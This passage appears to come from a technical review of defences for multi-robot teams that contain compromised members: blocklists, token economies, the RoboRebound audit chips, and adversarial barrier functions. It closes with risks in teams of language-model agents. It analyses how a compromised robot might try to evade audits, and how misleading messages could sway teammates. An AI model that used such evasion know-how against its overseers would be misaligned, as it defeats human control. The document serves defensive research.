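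Reflections make fingerprints easier to tell apart, so steel shelves should help. In a chamber that absorbed reflections, the drone confused two senders less than about 3 degrees apart, but indoors it could separate them even when they were in line. False alarms are the bigger problem for the warehouse. With a false-alarm rate of 3% per robot, one check of ten genuine robots would wrongly flag at least one about a quarter of the time, if the errors are independent. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) notes that noise in the radio signal limits such methods to probabilistic guarantees.

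Gil and colleagues also assumed that the drones doing the checking were honest. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) describes a lighter version that needs only one antenna and some small tags that take turns reflecting the signal. The delivery robots should use keys as their main protection and a radio check to catch a stolen key.

### Accusations and the blocklist

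Knowing who sent a report doesn't show whether it is true. The Decentralized Blocklist Protocol, which Wardega and colleagues proposed in 2023, lets robots work out a shared list of members to ignore without a central planner. It assumes that each robot has an issued key, and it has three steps:

1. A robot that catches another one misbehaving signs an accusation, which names the robot it accuses.
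2. Every honest robot that receives the accusation broadcasts it again, so that it floods the network.
3. Each robot finds the largest possible set of accusations in which no robot appears twice, and ignores every robot in that set.

Mathematicians call such a set a maximum matching, and a standard algorithm finds one quickly. All the robots run the same version, so once they have received the same accusations, they ignore the same robots.

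What justifies an accusation depends on the job. Suppose the robots are following a moving target, and robot i is close to where robot j claims to have seen it, but sees nothing. Robot i accuses robot j if

Δp < r − dΔt,

where Δp is the distance from robot i to the reported place, r is how far robots can see, d is the target's top speed and Δt is the age of the report. If robots can see 5 metres, the target moves at up to 0.5 metres per second and the report is 4 seconds old, robot i must be within 3 metres of the place. Otherwise the target could have moved out of view. Another rule catches a robot whose successive sightings are too far apart for the target to have covered the distance.

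The earlier example of seven robots, two of which report false sightings of a target, shows how the matching works. The robots have numbers from 0 to 6, and the liars are 1 and 6. Robots 0 and 5 make the wasted trips, and robot 3 can see the real target. Together they make four accusations:

- 0 accuses 1
- 5 accuses 6
- 3 accuses 1
- 3 accuses 6

Each accusation involves robot 1 or robot 6, so a set in which no robot appears twice can contain at most two accusations. The algorithm picks "0 accuses 1" and "3 accuses 6". The team ignores reports from robots 0, 1, 3 and 6, and continues to trust robots 2, 4 and 5.

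### Why the blocklist can't grow too long

The protocol assumes that honest robots never accuse one another. Each accusation therefore involves at least one Byzantine robot, because if the accuser is honest, the robot it accuses must be Byzantine. No two of the chosen accusations share a robot, so each involves a different Byzantine robot. If there are f Byzantine robots, the set contains at most f accusations, and the team ignores at most 2f robots.

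For the same reason, a liar's false accusations can cause at most one honest robot to be ignored, and the liar is ignored along with it. Robot 6 could accuse all five honest robots, but only one of those accusations could be in the set.

The list contains every liar only if, for any group of liars, at least as many honest robots have accused a member of the group or been accused by one. If robot 3 had been the only accuser, one of the two liars would have stayed trusted, because both accusations would have involved robot 3 and one honest robot can discredit only one liar.

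The list can also exclude a robot the team needs. In the seven-robot case, the team ignores robot 3, the only robot that can see the target. Robot 3 keeps following the target and passing on messages, but the others can't use its sightings. Picking "5 accuses 6" instead of "3 accuses 6" would have kept robot 3 off the list. Once there are enough accusations, every maximum matching includes all the liars, so a designer can safely break ties in favour of the robots the team needs most, as long as every robot applies the same rule.

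For the delivery team, two liars can cause at most four robots to be ignored, leaving at least six trusted robots, all honest. Three liars would leave at least four trusted robots, four liars would leave at least two, and five could leave none. The operator doesn't have to choose f in advance. The team can also still vote while the list is incomplete. The first pair contains at least one liar, so removing it leaves eight robots with at most one liar among them, and a team needs only four members to tolerate one liar.

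The protocol also needs little radio time. Eight honest robots can make at most 16 different accusations against two liars, and the liars can make 18 of their own. If each of the ten robots broadcasts each accusation once, that is 340 broadcasts, compared with the 585 messages that Lamport and colleagues' unsigned algorithm takes to convey a single value. The accusations must reach every honest robot even if the liars refuse to pass them on, so for f = 2 the other robots must stay connected over time whichever two fall silent.

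### Simulations with up to 100 liars

Wardega and colleagues tested the protocol in simulations where robots had to follow a target, synchronise their clocks, or work out their own positions from radio contact with others.

| Job | Honest robots | Liars | The lie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 200 | 100 | The target is next to me | Almost no error once all the liars were on the list |
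| Clocks | 100, of which 50 could read the true time | 45 | The time is 1,000 steps later than it is | Errors of up to 1,000 steps until about step 400, then normal |
| Positions | 120, of which 80 knew their own position | 50 | My position is up to 20 metres off in each direction | Errors near 20 metres at first, then low |

In the tracking job, the robots had listed all the liars after about 200 steps according to one part of the paper and 400 according to another. Trimming extreme values did much worse. With F set to 100, information about the target couldn't spread, and with F set to 15, only part of the swarm could follow the target. The pattern was the same in the clock job.

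These teams are much larger than in most tests of Byzantine robots, and the protocol coped with a third of the team lying. But it doesn't prevent harm before the accusations spread, as the clock errors show. The list may also have included up to 100 of the 200 honest trackers. The swarm could spare them, but a team of ten delivery robots has much less room for such losses. The liars were also easy to catch because they kept repeating lies that broke the accusation rules. The experiments as described don't include liars that otherwise behave well but use false accusations to remove the most useful honest robots.

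### When an honest robot accuses another

The assumption that honest robots never accuse wrongly is the weakest part of the protocol. Suppose robot 2 correctly reports a carton in aisle 6, and then someone removes the carton. Robot 5 drives past, sees an empty floor and accuses robot 2. The team now ignores two honest robots.

Mistaken accusations between honest robots can push the number of ignored robots above the limit of 2f. With two liars and two mistaken accusations between separate pairs of honest robots, a team of ten could ignore eight of its members. A mistaken accusation can also leave a liar trusted. For example, robot 5 might be the only robot to accuse robot 4, which is lying, but also wrongly accuse robot 2. Only one of these accusations can be in the set because both involve robot 5. If the algorithm picks the one against robot 2, the team keeps trusting robot 4.

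Accusations never expire, so even rare mistakes add up. If ten honest robots each checked 50 reports a day and were wrong once in 1,000 checks, the team would make a mistaken accusation every two days on average. It could lose two trusted robots each time, and so have none left after ten days, even with no attacker.

An attacker can also cause mistaken accusations deliberately. After robot 2 reports the carton, a compromised robot could push it out of the aisle and wait for robot 5 to accuse robot 2. Wardega and colleagues left mistaken accusations to future work.

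The operator can reduce the risk by allowing immediate accusations only for claims that are physically impossible, such as a robot reporting two positions too far apart for its top speed. For other claims, a robot could wait until it has caught another robot twice, on separate occasions, before accusing it. If mistakes are independent, this cuts the rate of false accusations from one in 1,000 to one in a million. However, a liar can then be caught once without being accused, and waiting won't help if a scratched lens causes the same mistake each time.

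### Reputation scores

A reputation score lets a team respond to a mistake without shutting a robot out. Each robot gives every teammate a number, raises it when a report proves correct, lowers it when one proves false, and uses it as a weight. In an earlier example, nine honest robots estimated that aisle 3 took 10 seconds to cross and robot 4 claimed 100. Plain averaging gave 19. If robot 4's weight has fallen to 0.1 and the others' weights are 1, the result is

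(9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100) / 9.1 ≈ 11.

An honest robot that makes one mistake loses a little influence, which it can regain. However, a compromised robot can behave well for a month and then start lying while its reputation score is still perfect.

When each robot keeps its own scores, a liar also loses its influence slowly. Robot 4 may have a poor score with the robots it has deceived and a good one with the rest. Wardega and colleagues point out that a liar keeps its influence until F + 1 honest robots have marked it down. Robots can run consensus on the scores instead, but each robot then has nine more values to agree on, and a liar can report false scores.

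### A shared record with a price for lying

Some researchers have robots keep a shared record of reports and scores, called a blockchain. Each robot stores a copy, made up of blocks of signed messages. Each block contains a code computed from the previous block, so changing an old message would invalidate the codes in all later blocks. The robots also run a shared program, called a smart contract, that applies the same rules to every copy. Once the copies match, a robot can't have one score in aisle 1 and another in aisle 9.

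Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020), in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, used such a record to penalize lying. Twenty simulated robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated the share that was white. The true share was 75%, and the lying robots always reported 0%.

A robot had to deposit 40 digital coins to send a report. Robots earned an average of about 11 coins every 45 seconds by solving computational puzzles, so a robot relying on puzzles alone could send a report roughly every 160 seconds. After every 20 reports, the program accepted those within 20 percentage points of its current estimate and divided all 800 deposited coins among their senders. If 15 reports were accepted, each of their senders got back about 53 coins, and the other five lost their 40.

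This also stops Sybil attacks, because a new identity starts with no coins. In the simulations, one robot with many false names defeated both averaging and trimming, but not the deposit rule. An attacker's wealth limits how many reports it can buy. The simulated robots all had the same computing power, but an attacker with a faster computer could solve more puzzles and buy more reports.

The team tolerated liars less well than the word "secures" in the title suggests. The program counts all of the first 20 reports because it has no estimate yet to compare them with. If each robot sends one report and five of them lie, the first estimate is about 56%, which is close enough to 75% for an accurate report to be accepted. With six liars, the estimate is 52.5%, and the program would reject accurate reports, though honest readings vary and some are still accepted. In a test where the robots stopped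 once their estimate had settled, the average error with seven liars was about 20 percentage points.

The comparison also put trimming at a disadvantage. Robots had only 2.4 neighbours on average, far too few for trimming with F = 2 to work properly. Strobel and colleagues also measured the error from a robot picked at random, which could be a liar. With seven liars, about a third of the picks would have returned 0% however well the honest robots agreed. The shared record avoided this problem because even the liars held the team's estimate.

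### The token economy and its fixed threshold

The next version, in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023), used real robots as well as simulated ones. It applied a similar rule: robots deposit tokens for each report they send and earn tokens for useful ones. Robots that send false reports eventually run out of tokens and can't send more reports.

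Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, tested this rule in simulated teams whose membership changed. The rule worked when the team began with eight honest robots and a new robot that sent crude false reports joined every two minutes. But it failed when half of the original eight sent false reports, even though every newcomer was honest, because those false reports had already set the estimate that newcomers' reports had to match.

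A smarter liar can also exploit the threshold, because everyone can read it in the shared program. The program accepted reports within 10 percentage points of the current estimate, so Zakir and colleagues had liars report 9 points below it. These reports passed, and the estimate drifted towards zero.

How far it drifts should depend on the honest robots' sensors. Suppose eight honest robots all measure 25% and two liars always report 9 points below the estimate. The estimate settles where

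m = 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × (m − 9), which gives m = 22.75.

That error is small, but the white tiles on the simulated floor were clustered, so honest robots' readings varied widely and many fell outside the threshold. The defence depends partly on accurate sensors.

Zakir and colleagues replaced the public threshold with a vote. Each robot decides privately which others it suspects and submits a list, and the team removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. In a team of ten, two liars can't remove an honest robot by themselves, whereas under the blocklist protocol one false accusation may be enough. But five robots have to suspect a liar before the team removes it. The vote still removed some honest robots, and more often when the liars were subtle.

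### Swarm Oracle

*Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets a clearer limit on how many lying robots a token system can tolerate. Twelve small robots had to find a coloured landmark and agree on its colour. Each started with the same number of tokens and deposited a fixed fraction of them with every report. A decision needed total deposits of two-thirds of the maximum the whole team could deposit, and the side with more than half of the deposited tokens won.

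Raising the two-thirds requirement would let liars with less than a third of the tokens block every decision by staying silent, and lowering it would let them win a vote. If all ten robots in the delivery team had equal tokens, seven would have to vote for a decision to be made, and four of those votes would win. Three liars could neither block a decision nor win one, but four could do both. The 3f + 1 rule gives the same limit.

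After each vote, the winners receive the losers' deposits and newly issued tokens. Suppose each delivery robot has 100 tokens and deposits a third of them, and the program issues 333 new tokens per decision, as the *Swarm Oracle* settings would imply. Five honest robots vote one way and the two liars vote the other.

| Robots | Tokens each, before | Tokens each, after | Group's share, before | Group's share, after |
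|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five honest voters | 100 | 180 | 50% | 67.5% |
| Three honest robots that didn't vote | 100 | 100 | 30% | 22.5% |
| Two liars | 100 | 67 | 20% | 10% |

One failed lie halves the liars' influence. The new tokens also reduce the share held by robots that don't vote, which discourages attackers from blocking decisions by staying silent. However, the program can't distinguish silent attackers from honest robots that are stuck behind a shelf.

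The 12 real robots made no wrong decisions in 200 trials, including some with up to four attackers. One or two attackers increased decision time by less than half, but three or four slowed decisions sharply. Some attackers parked side by side to form a wall in front of the landmark. This was about as disruptive as the worst combination of lying and silence, and the attackers lost their tokens more slowly.

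The attackers took over in five of 400 longer simulations, each with four attackers among 12 robots. That many attackers leaves no margin for error, because eight robots are enough for a decision and one mistake by an honest robot gives the attackers five of the eight votes. In the other 395 simulations, the attackers lost most of their influence after about five decisions. The average time to a decision fell from 6 minutes to 3.7, and the number of reports fell from 22 to 13.

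The cost of the three systems depends mostly on how robots add blocks to the record.

| System | Price of a rejected report | Liars tolerated | Computing and radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strobel and colleagues, 2020 | 40 coins | Tested up to 7 of 20, with growing errors | Constant puzzle-solving; about 150 bytes per message and a few kilobytes per second; a 6.8-megabyte record per run |
| Token economy, 2023 | The deposit | Failed when half of the original team lied | More processor time, memory and disk space |
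| *Swarm Oracle*, 2025 | The deposit, a fixed fraction of the robot's tokens | Up to a third of all tokens | No puzzles; one block every 10 seconds, on a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a very cheap computer |

Most of the 2020 runs lasted 1,000 seconds. At the same rate, the record would grow by nearly 600 megabytes a day, so a fleet running permanently would have to delete old data. The trade site Rocking Robots calls the 2023 system's extra load manageable. Pacheco and colleagues cite earlier measurements on 8 to 24 robots, and on up to 120 in simulation, that support the same conclusion for systems like theirs.

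Time is a more serious limit than computing power. In the *Swarm Oracle* trials, a block took 5.5 seconds on average to reach another robot, and a decision took minutes. That is fast enough for deciding whether to close an aisle, but too slow for deciding which robot goes first at a crossing.

The delivery robots may not need a blockchain. A blockchain's main advantage is that no single computer has to be trustworthy, which matters when robots belong to owners who distrust one another. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* uses a blockchain for such robots. If the operator already trusts the central planner with every route, the planner can keep the tokens in an ordinary database and apply the same deposit rule.

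### Exclusion or recovery

The blocklist protocol excludes robots permanently, while *Swarm Oracle* lets them earn back their influence. Pacheco and colleagues argue against exclusion because fault detection is sometimes wrong and many faults are temporary. A robot with a dirty lens may report correctly again an hour later, and a team that works alone for months can't keep losing members to such faults.

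An attacker can recover lost tokens just as an honest robot can. In the worked example, a liar falls from 10% of the tokens to 5%. If it then votes correctly in five decisions with seven voters each, it gets back to 10%. At four to six minutes per decision, it could lie again about every half hour. These lies only cause delays while the liars hold less than a third of the tokens, but the liars can also raise their combined share by voting correctly. If both suspects vote correctly every time and only five of the eight honest robots take part, the suspects collect two-sevenths of all new tokens. Their combined share then rises from 20% towards 29%, which is close to a third.

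A robot with a low score has almost no tokens left to lose, so it could keep making false proposals and waste the team's time. Pacheco and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum score to open a new proposal, while still letting robots below it vote on existing ones. Robots can also earn tokens by copying the reports of reputable teammates. Encrypting the votes until they are counted would prevent this.

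The right choice depends on whether anyone can inspect the robots. Pacheco and colleagues accept that detecting a fault may be enough in a warehouse, where technicians can service or remove the faulty robot. A reprogrammed robot doesn't recover by itself, so good behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe. The operator should ignore its reports until a technician has restored its software and issued it a new key, and should also have a way to stop its motors.

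The team could then put a returning robot on probation. In simulations by Zakir and colleagues, newcomers had to contribute either one or ten valid estimates before they could vote on removals. When ten were required instead of one, the teams mistakenly removed fewer honest robots and caught about as many liars or more.

Inspection also makes the blocklist much less wasteful. Suppose the delivery robots' list contains two pairs: robots 2 and 4, and robots 5 and 9. If at most two robots are compromised and no honest robot has accused another honest one, each pair contains exactly one compromised robot. The technician can then learn the state of all four by inspecting one robot from each pair, and the two honest ones can go back to work.

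## Stopping a compromised robot from doing physical damage

Even if the other robots put robot 4 on their blocklist, it can still ram a shelf, push robot 1 off course or park across aisle 3. The operator could order it to stop, but the intruder has replaced the program that would carry out the order. Another component on the robot therefore has to be able to cut the motors.

Gandhi and colleagues designed RoboRebound, a system that guarantees that a misbehaving robot loses control of its motors and radio within a fixed time. They call this guarantee bounded-time interaction. The system doesn't prevent the misbehaviour itself.

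### Two chips on every robot

RoboRebound adds two small chips to each robot. The sensor chip sits between the sensors and the main controller, and the actuator chip sits between the main controller and both the motors and the radio. Both chips pass data along and keep track of what they passed. They have permanent programs, can't be reset by the main controller, and can't be bypassed without soldering, so they should still work after a short break-in like the one in the charging area.

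The chips also hold a secret key that the main controller has no access to. The operator issues a new key for each mission, and the actuator chip passes on no motor commands until it receives that key. If a compromised controller withholds the key, the robot stays parked.

The main controller keeps a log of its sensor readings, radio messages and motor commands. Because the intruder's program could falsify this log, each chip computes a running code from the data it passes on:

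h_i = H(h_{i−1}, d_i)

Here d_i is the newest entry and H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code such that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same code. As in a blockchain, each code depends on the one before, so tampering with any entry changes the final code. The chip outputs the final code in a form that only a holder of the secret key could have produced. Another robot can then recompute the codes from the log and check that the last one matches the chip's.

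### Audits and tokens

Every few seconds, each robot asks several others to audit the newest part of its log. An audit has four steps:

1. The robot sends the auditor this part of the log, its own recorded state at the start of it, and the codes from both chips.
2. The auditor recomputes the codes to check that the log is complete and unaltered.
3. The auditor starts a copy of the official control program from the recorded state, feeds it the logged inputs, and compares its outputs with the logged motor commands and messages.
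4. If everything matches, the auditor's actuator chip issues a token. If not, the auditor ignores the request.

The audited robot passes its tokens to its actuator chip, which regularly checks for unexpired tokens from at least f + 1 other robots. If there are too few, the chip puts the robot into safe mode. With f = 2, each delivery robot needs valid tokens from three other robots at all times. Each token carries the time shown by the audited robot's chip, so the robots don't need synchronised clocks.

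Now suppose robot 4 turns towards a shelf. The table shows how it might try to keep its motors running.

| What robot 4 tries | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Logs its real motor commands | The official program produces different commands when the auditor replays the log |
| Logs the commands an honest robot would have given | The log doesn't match the actuator chip's code |
| Invents a sensor reading that would justify the turn | The log doesn't match the sensor chip's code |
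| Avoids audits or drives out of radio range | Its existing tokens expire |
| Forges a token or reuses an old one | It doesn't have the secret key, and old tokens carry old times |
| Gets its accomplice, robot 9, to vouch for it | This gives it one token, and it needs three |

The sensor chip stops a robot from falsely blaming its drift on a strong wind, as in the earlier example. Other robots still can't feel the wind, but they can tell whether the robot's sensors reported it.

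Requiring three tokens also leaves some margin for more than one compromised robot. A robot can't issue a token to itself, so if two robots are compromised, each can get only one token from the other, and if three are compromised, each can get only two from the others.

Compromised robots could also withhold tokens from an honest robot, which would then ask other auditors. The chips limit how often each robot can request audits, so a compromised robot can't keep the others too busy to audit anyone else.

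### What the tests measured

In the simulation described earlier, ten compromised robots kept much of a flock of 125 from its destination. Gandhi and colleagues tested their defence on a smaller flock of 25 robots in an area 100 metres square. An attacker took over one robot after 15 seconds and used it to broadcast false positions in the other robots' names, faster than those robots could broadcast their real ones.

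Without RoboRebound, the honest robots were still keeping away from the destination when the simulation ended at 150 seconds. With RoboRebound, the compromised robot immediately began failing audits, and its actuator chip disabled it once its tokens expired. The attack briefly disturbed the formation, but the honest robots ended up in roughly the same place as they did without an attacker.

This is good evidence that the system can end a campaign of false messages, but weaker evidence that it can prevent physical damage, because the simulated attacker didn't ram anything. The defended run also had only one compromised robot, so it didn't test collusion. The claim that the system can defend against colluding robots rests on the security argument, which is convincing if the chips work as intended.

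Gandhi and colleagues added both chips to a small wheeled robot to test whether cheap chips could do the work. The chips cost about €3.16 each, or about €63 for a team of ten robots with two chips each, not counting the cost of redesigning the circuit boards. The sensor chip needed 106 lines of code and the actuator chip 145, short enough for a person to check line by line. The actuator chip also runs a radio driver, which the operator should have checked too, since a bug there might let an attacker in.

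The worst-case load was 17.28% of the actuator chip's processing time and 5.99% of the sensor chip's, assuming ten neighbours, f = 3 and an audit every 4 seconds. These figures come from multiplying the time each operation takes by how often the chip would have to do it, so they show that the chips are fast enough but not that the complete system can stop a real robot.

Radio traffic is also modest. In the flock of 25, each robot's log grew by about 0.8 kilobytes a second. Sending that to three auditors would take about 2.4 kilobytes a second, plus a little for the replies.

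### How far a robot gets before it stops

At 8 metres per second, the speed of Ocado's robots, a robot travels 32 metres between audits 4 seconds apart. A compromised robot can travel farther before it has to shut down, because its token has to last longer than 4 seconds. Otherwise, honest robots would shut down while waiting for their next audit. A robot that then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs another 6.4 metres to stop.

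Gandhi and colleagues argue that the guarantee is enough for flocking because a flock recovers once the false messages stop. They acknowledge that a compromised robot might have time to crash into another. They suggest keeping some distance between robots, but few warehouses have room to leave 32 metres around every robot.

More frequent audits give only limited extra protection. Audits account for most of the actuator chip's work, so running them every second instead of every 4 seconds would raise its load to roughly two-thirds of capacity. A robot moving at 8 metres per second would still travel at least 8 metres between audits.

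Lower speeds help more. If tokens last 5 seconds, a delivery robot moving at 2 metres per second can travel 10 metres before its chip acts. To reduce that distance to 3 metres, the operator would have to limit the robot to 0.6 metres per second. The limit has to be somewhere the intruder can't change it, such as in the motor electronics or the actuator chip, because an intruder who replaced the main controller's program would also remove any speed limit in it.

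### What the fleet needs

An audit works only if the control program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. If robot 1 chooses at random whether to enter aisle 3, an auditor's copy may choose differently, and robot 1 will fail the audit even though it ran the program correctly. The robot could log its random choices as if they were inputs, but a compromised controller could then choose deliberately and log the choice as random. The random numbers would therefore have to come from the sensor chip.

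Each robot also needs enough honest auditors within radio range. With f = 2, it must reach five others to be sure of getting three tokens, because two might refuse. Gandhi and colleagues consider it unlikely that compromised robots could surround an honest one and cut it off, and cite outdoor tests in which robots within 20 metres of one another communicated almost perfectly. In the warehouse, steel shelves that block radio signals are a bigger problem. If robot 3 loses contact for longer than its tokens last, its chip stops it in the middle of an aisle.

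The operator therefore must choose between long-lasting tokens, which give a compromised robot more time to do damage, and short ones, which stop more honest robots by mistake. No honest robot went into safe mode in the simulations that measured the system's overhead. But these typically lasted 50 seconds, too short to show how often a robot behind shelves would lose its tokens during a shift. Auditors mounted on the shelves, with the same chips as the robots, might reduce the problem.

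The chips are much easier to build into a new robot than to add to an existing one. They must be in place before the break-in, so they can't make the two suspect robots safe tonight. Very small chips would have difficulty passing on the data from a lidar, a laser scanner many robots use to detect obstacles. A larger chip could handle it, but would be harder to check for errors. Some processors already have a protected area for trusted programs, but these areas are much more complex than the two chips and give an attacker more to exploit.

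Finally, an audit checks only that a robot followed its program, so it can't detect false inputs. If someone moves the floor markings and causes an uncompromised robot to drive into a shelf, the robot will still pass every audit. A compromised robot that behaves perfectly for a month will also pass during that month, but once it misbehaves it still has only the same short time to do damage.

### Keeping honest robots out of the way

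Honest robots can use the time before safe mode to avoid a collision. A common tool for this is a control barrier function, which limits how quickly a robot may approach danger. The designer picks a function h of the robots' positions that is zero or more when they are safe and negative when they aren't. The controller must then satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The further the robots are from danger, the faster h may fall. When h reaches zero, it may not fall at all, so robots that start in the safe region stay there.

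Suppose robots 1 and 2 are heading towards each other in aisle 3 and must stay at least 1 metre apart. If D is the distance between them, h = D − 1. Taking α(h) = h, with time in seconds, the rule becomes

closing speed ≤ D − 1.

Two robots 5 metres apart may approach each other at up to 4 metres per second. The limit falls to 1 metre per second at 2 metres apart, and at 1 metre they must stop approaching. Each robot's controller picks the command closest to its original one that obeys these limits, so it changes nothing if the original already obeys them.

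The closing speed depends on both robots, and ordinary versions of the method assume that each keeps to its share of the limit. At 3 metres apart, for example, the limit is 2 metres per second, so each robot may advance at 1 metre per second. If robot 2 is replaced by robot 4, which advances at 2 metres per second, robot 1 will still advance at 1. The gap then closes at 3 metres per second, and the guarantee fails even though robot 1 did what the method required.

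### When the other robot is trying to collide

Usevitch and Panagou (2021), in *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, removed the assumption of cooperation. If r_i is the part of dh/dt that comes from robot i, the honest robots must choose their commands so that

Σ r_i (honest robots) + Σ lowest possible r_j (adversaries) ≥ −α(h) + margin.

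The honest robots plan for the most harmful command each adversary could give, so their plan also covers any less harmful one. The margin is needed because a controller updates its commands only at intervals. A robot moving at 8 metres per second with four updates a second travels 2 metres between updates, and the rule has to hold throughout that distance.

In aisle 3, robot 1 would now assume that robot 4 can charge at 2 metres per second. If we ignore the margin, robot 1's forward speed can be at most D − 3 metres per second. It must stop when the gap is 3 metres and reverse at 1 metre per second when the gap is 2 metres. As the gap approaches 1 metre, it must reverse at almost 2 metres per second, the assumed speed of robot 4.

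Usevitch and Panagou simulated five wheeled robots, two of which chased the nearest honest robot. The honest robots stayed safe throughout with the margin but briefly broke the safety limit without it. In a second simulation, four honest robots moving in three dimensions stayed safe from four pursuers and ten obstacles. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) also applies the approach to robots that chase others.

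The wheeled pursuers had only half the honest robots' top speed, and those in the second simulation had three-quarters. The delivery robots are all equally fast, so robot 1 could keep its distance from robot 4 but not outrun it. Usevitch and Panagou also point out that no method can guarantee safety if adversaries surround a robot or pin it against an obstacle, which could easily happen in an aisle with a closed end. If no command satisfies the inequality, the controller uses the one that comes closest.

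With RoboRebound, however, robot 1 has to retreat only until robot 4's tokens expire. If that takes 5 seconds, robot 4 travels 10 metres. If the gap between them shrinks from 3 metres to about 1 in that time, robot 1 needs about 8 metres of clear aisle behind it. The operator could keep that much space free behind each robot in a narrow aisle, which is far more practical than a gap of 32 metres.

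The method also assumes that honest robots know which robots are adversaries, so robot 1 has to know that robot 4 is dangerous. If every robot treated every other as an adversary, two honest robots would start backing away from each other at 3 metres and could never pass in a wide aisle. The blocklist could identify some adversaries. Failed audits could identify others, but a RoboRebound auditor ignores the failed request without warning anyone, so the designer would have to add a warning.

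More recent theory in *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Usevitch, 2026) extends the worst-case approach to functions whose value is a matrix, which can capture safety rules that one number can't easily express. Earlier versions of these functions for teams assumed that all the robots cooperated. The functions can limit the matrix's eigenvalues, one of which can measure how well a network is connected, so they might eventually help robots that must avoid collisions and stay in contact.

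### Avoiding collisions while staying in contact

Safety and communication can pull robots in opposite directions, because they need to keep apart to avoid collisions but stay close enough to hear one another. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, combined both requirements in one controller. They wanted the honest robots to be able to agree by discarding extreme values, which usually means checking the robustness of the whole network. They proved that it is enough for every honest robot to have at least

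F + ⌊n/2⌋

neighbours, where the brackets mean rounding down. For ten robots with F = 2, that is seven. Each robot can count its own neighbours, so none of them needs a map of the network. Counting is enough here because the proof assumes that a malicious robot sends all its neighbours the same value.

The controller uses a barrier function h_i for each robot's neighbour count and another, h_ij, for the distance between each pair of neighbours. The count is smooth, so a link gradually counts for less as it nears the limit of radio range. Lee and Panagou combine the functions into

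φ = 1 − Σ exp(−w_r h_i) − Σ exp(−w_c h_ij),

where w_r and w_c are positive weights. If any h is negative, its exponential is greater than 1 and φ is negative as well. Keeping φ at zero or above therefore keeps every robot connected and clear of the others. Each robot takes responsibility for a share of this condition, using only what it can observe and what its neighbours report about their own connections.

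In simulation, 11 robots with a radio range of 3 metres tried to drive off in four directions. Two were malicious and sent random values. The honest robots stopped spreading out in time to keep the seven neighbours they needed, avoided collisions and agreed on a value. When the malicious robots understated their connections, the team stayed closer together because the others tried to keep them connected. When they overstated their connections, the team spread out more and one malicious robot dropped below seven neighbours, but the honest robots still agreed on a value. The proof covers only robots that misstate their connections by a constant amount.

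Flexible links can also save a lot of time. In *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions*, Lee and Panagou tested a centralised controller on 15 simulated robots that had to get through two obstacle courses while keeping their network robust.

| Method | Exit time, course 1 | Exit time, course 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed links between chosen robots | 47.7 s; 36 of 50 runs failed | 45.6 s; 18 of 50 runs failed |
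| Earlier method with flexible links | 13.5 s | 12.4 s |
| Lee and Panagou's controller | 11.7 s | 11.8 s |

The times for fixed links are averages over the successful runs. The controller also worked on eight small drones, one of them malicious, though a separate computer calculated all their commands. That paper left open whether a safe command would always exist once the controller also had to avoid collisions. In the 2025 version, a safe command always exists because a robot can meet its share of the condition by standing still. However, the proof relies on a simple model that assumes robots can stop instantly, which a loaded delivery robot can't do.

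Keeping seven neighbours at all times would also stop the ten delivery robots from spreading out to make deliveries, unless their radios covered most of the floor. The operator could use the controller only when the team needs to agree on something, and let the robots work apart the rest of the time.

The most important assumption here is that malicious robots steer by the same rules as the others and never collide on purpose. Lee and Panagou argue that a malicious robot would move normally to avoid detection, and they leave combined physical and false-message attacks to future work. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that is trying to influence a vote, but the intruder may have programmed robot 4 to ram something. An honest robot that backs away from robot 4 could also lose some of the seven neighbours it needs. The designer should put avoiding the collision first, since the team can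 always postpone a vote.

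## Teams whose planners are learned policies or language models

Most of the defences so far depend on written rules for what an honest robot should do. An auditor can replay a control program, and a robot can discard a crossing time of 100 seconds because every message is a number of seconds. Some newer teams have no such rules. In some of them, a neural network that learned by trial and error chooses each robot's moves. In others, each robot runs a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text, and plans by exchanging ordinary sentences with its teammates.

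Suppose the operator lets the ten delivery robots plan by writing to one another. Robot 4 writes, "Aisle 6 looks risky today, I'd go round," instead of reporting that the aisle is blocked. The other robots can't sort sentences from lowest to highest and discard the extremes, as they could with numbers. They would also struggle to justify accusing robot 4, because "looks risky" isn't clearly false even if the aisle turns out to be clear. An attacker who can alter messages between language-model agents may not need to compromise any robot, so these teams also need signed messages.

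A robot's choices are also harder to check. A learned policy consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and no document specifies the right move in each situation. Audits like those in RoboRebound could still confirm that robot 1 ran the official network, but not that the network chose well. With f = 2, three other robots would have to repeat all of robot 1's computation, so each robot would do about four times the computing it needs for its own plans. That is practical for a small control program but probably not for a language model.

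*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that classical Byzantine guarantees don't apply to networks of language models, partly because those guarantees assume deterministic and verifiable behaviour. This is slightly overstated, since Lamport and colleagues assumed only that loyal generals follow the algorithm, and nothing about how traitors behave. Language models can break even that assumption, because a model may fail to follow an algorithm when nobody has tampered with it. The survey's other, more serious objection is that the guarantees assume a fixed number of Byzantine members.

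### One fault in ten robots

Ten robots can reach agreement even if three of them are Byzantine, and the proof holds whatever caused the faults. But whether three is a realistic limit depends heavily on the cause. If all ten robots run copies of the same network, an input that causes an error in one copy will probably cause errors in the others too.

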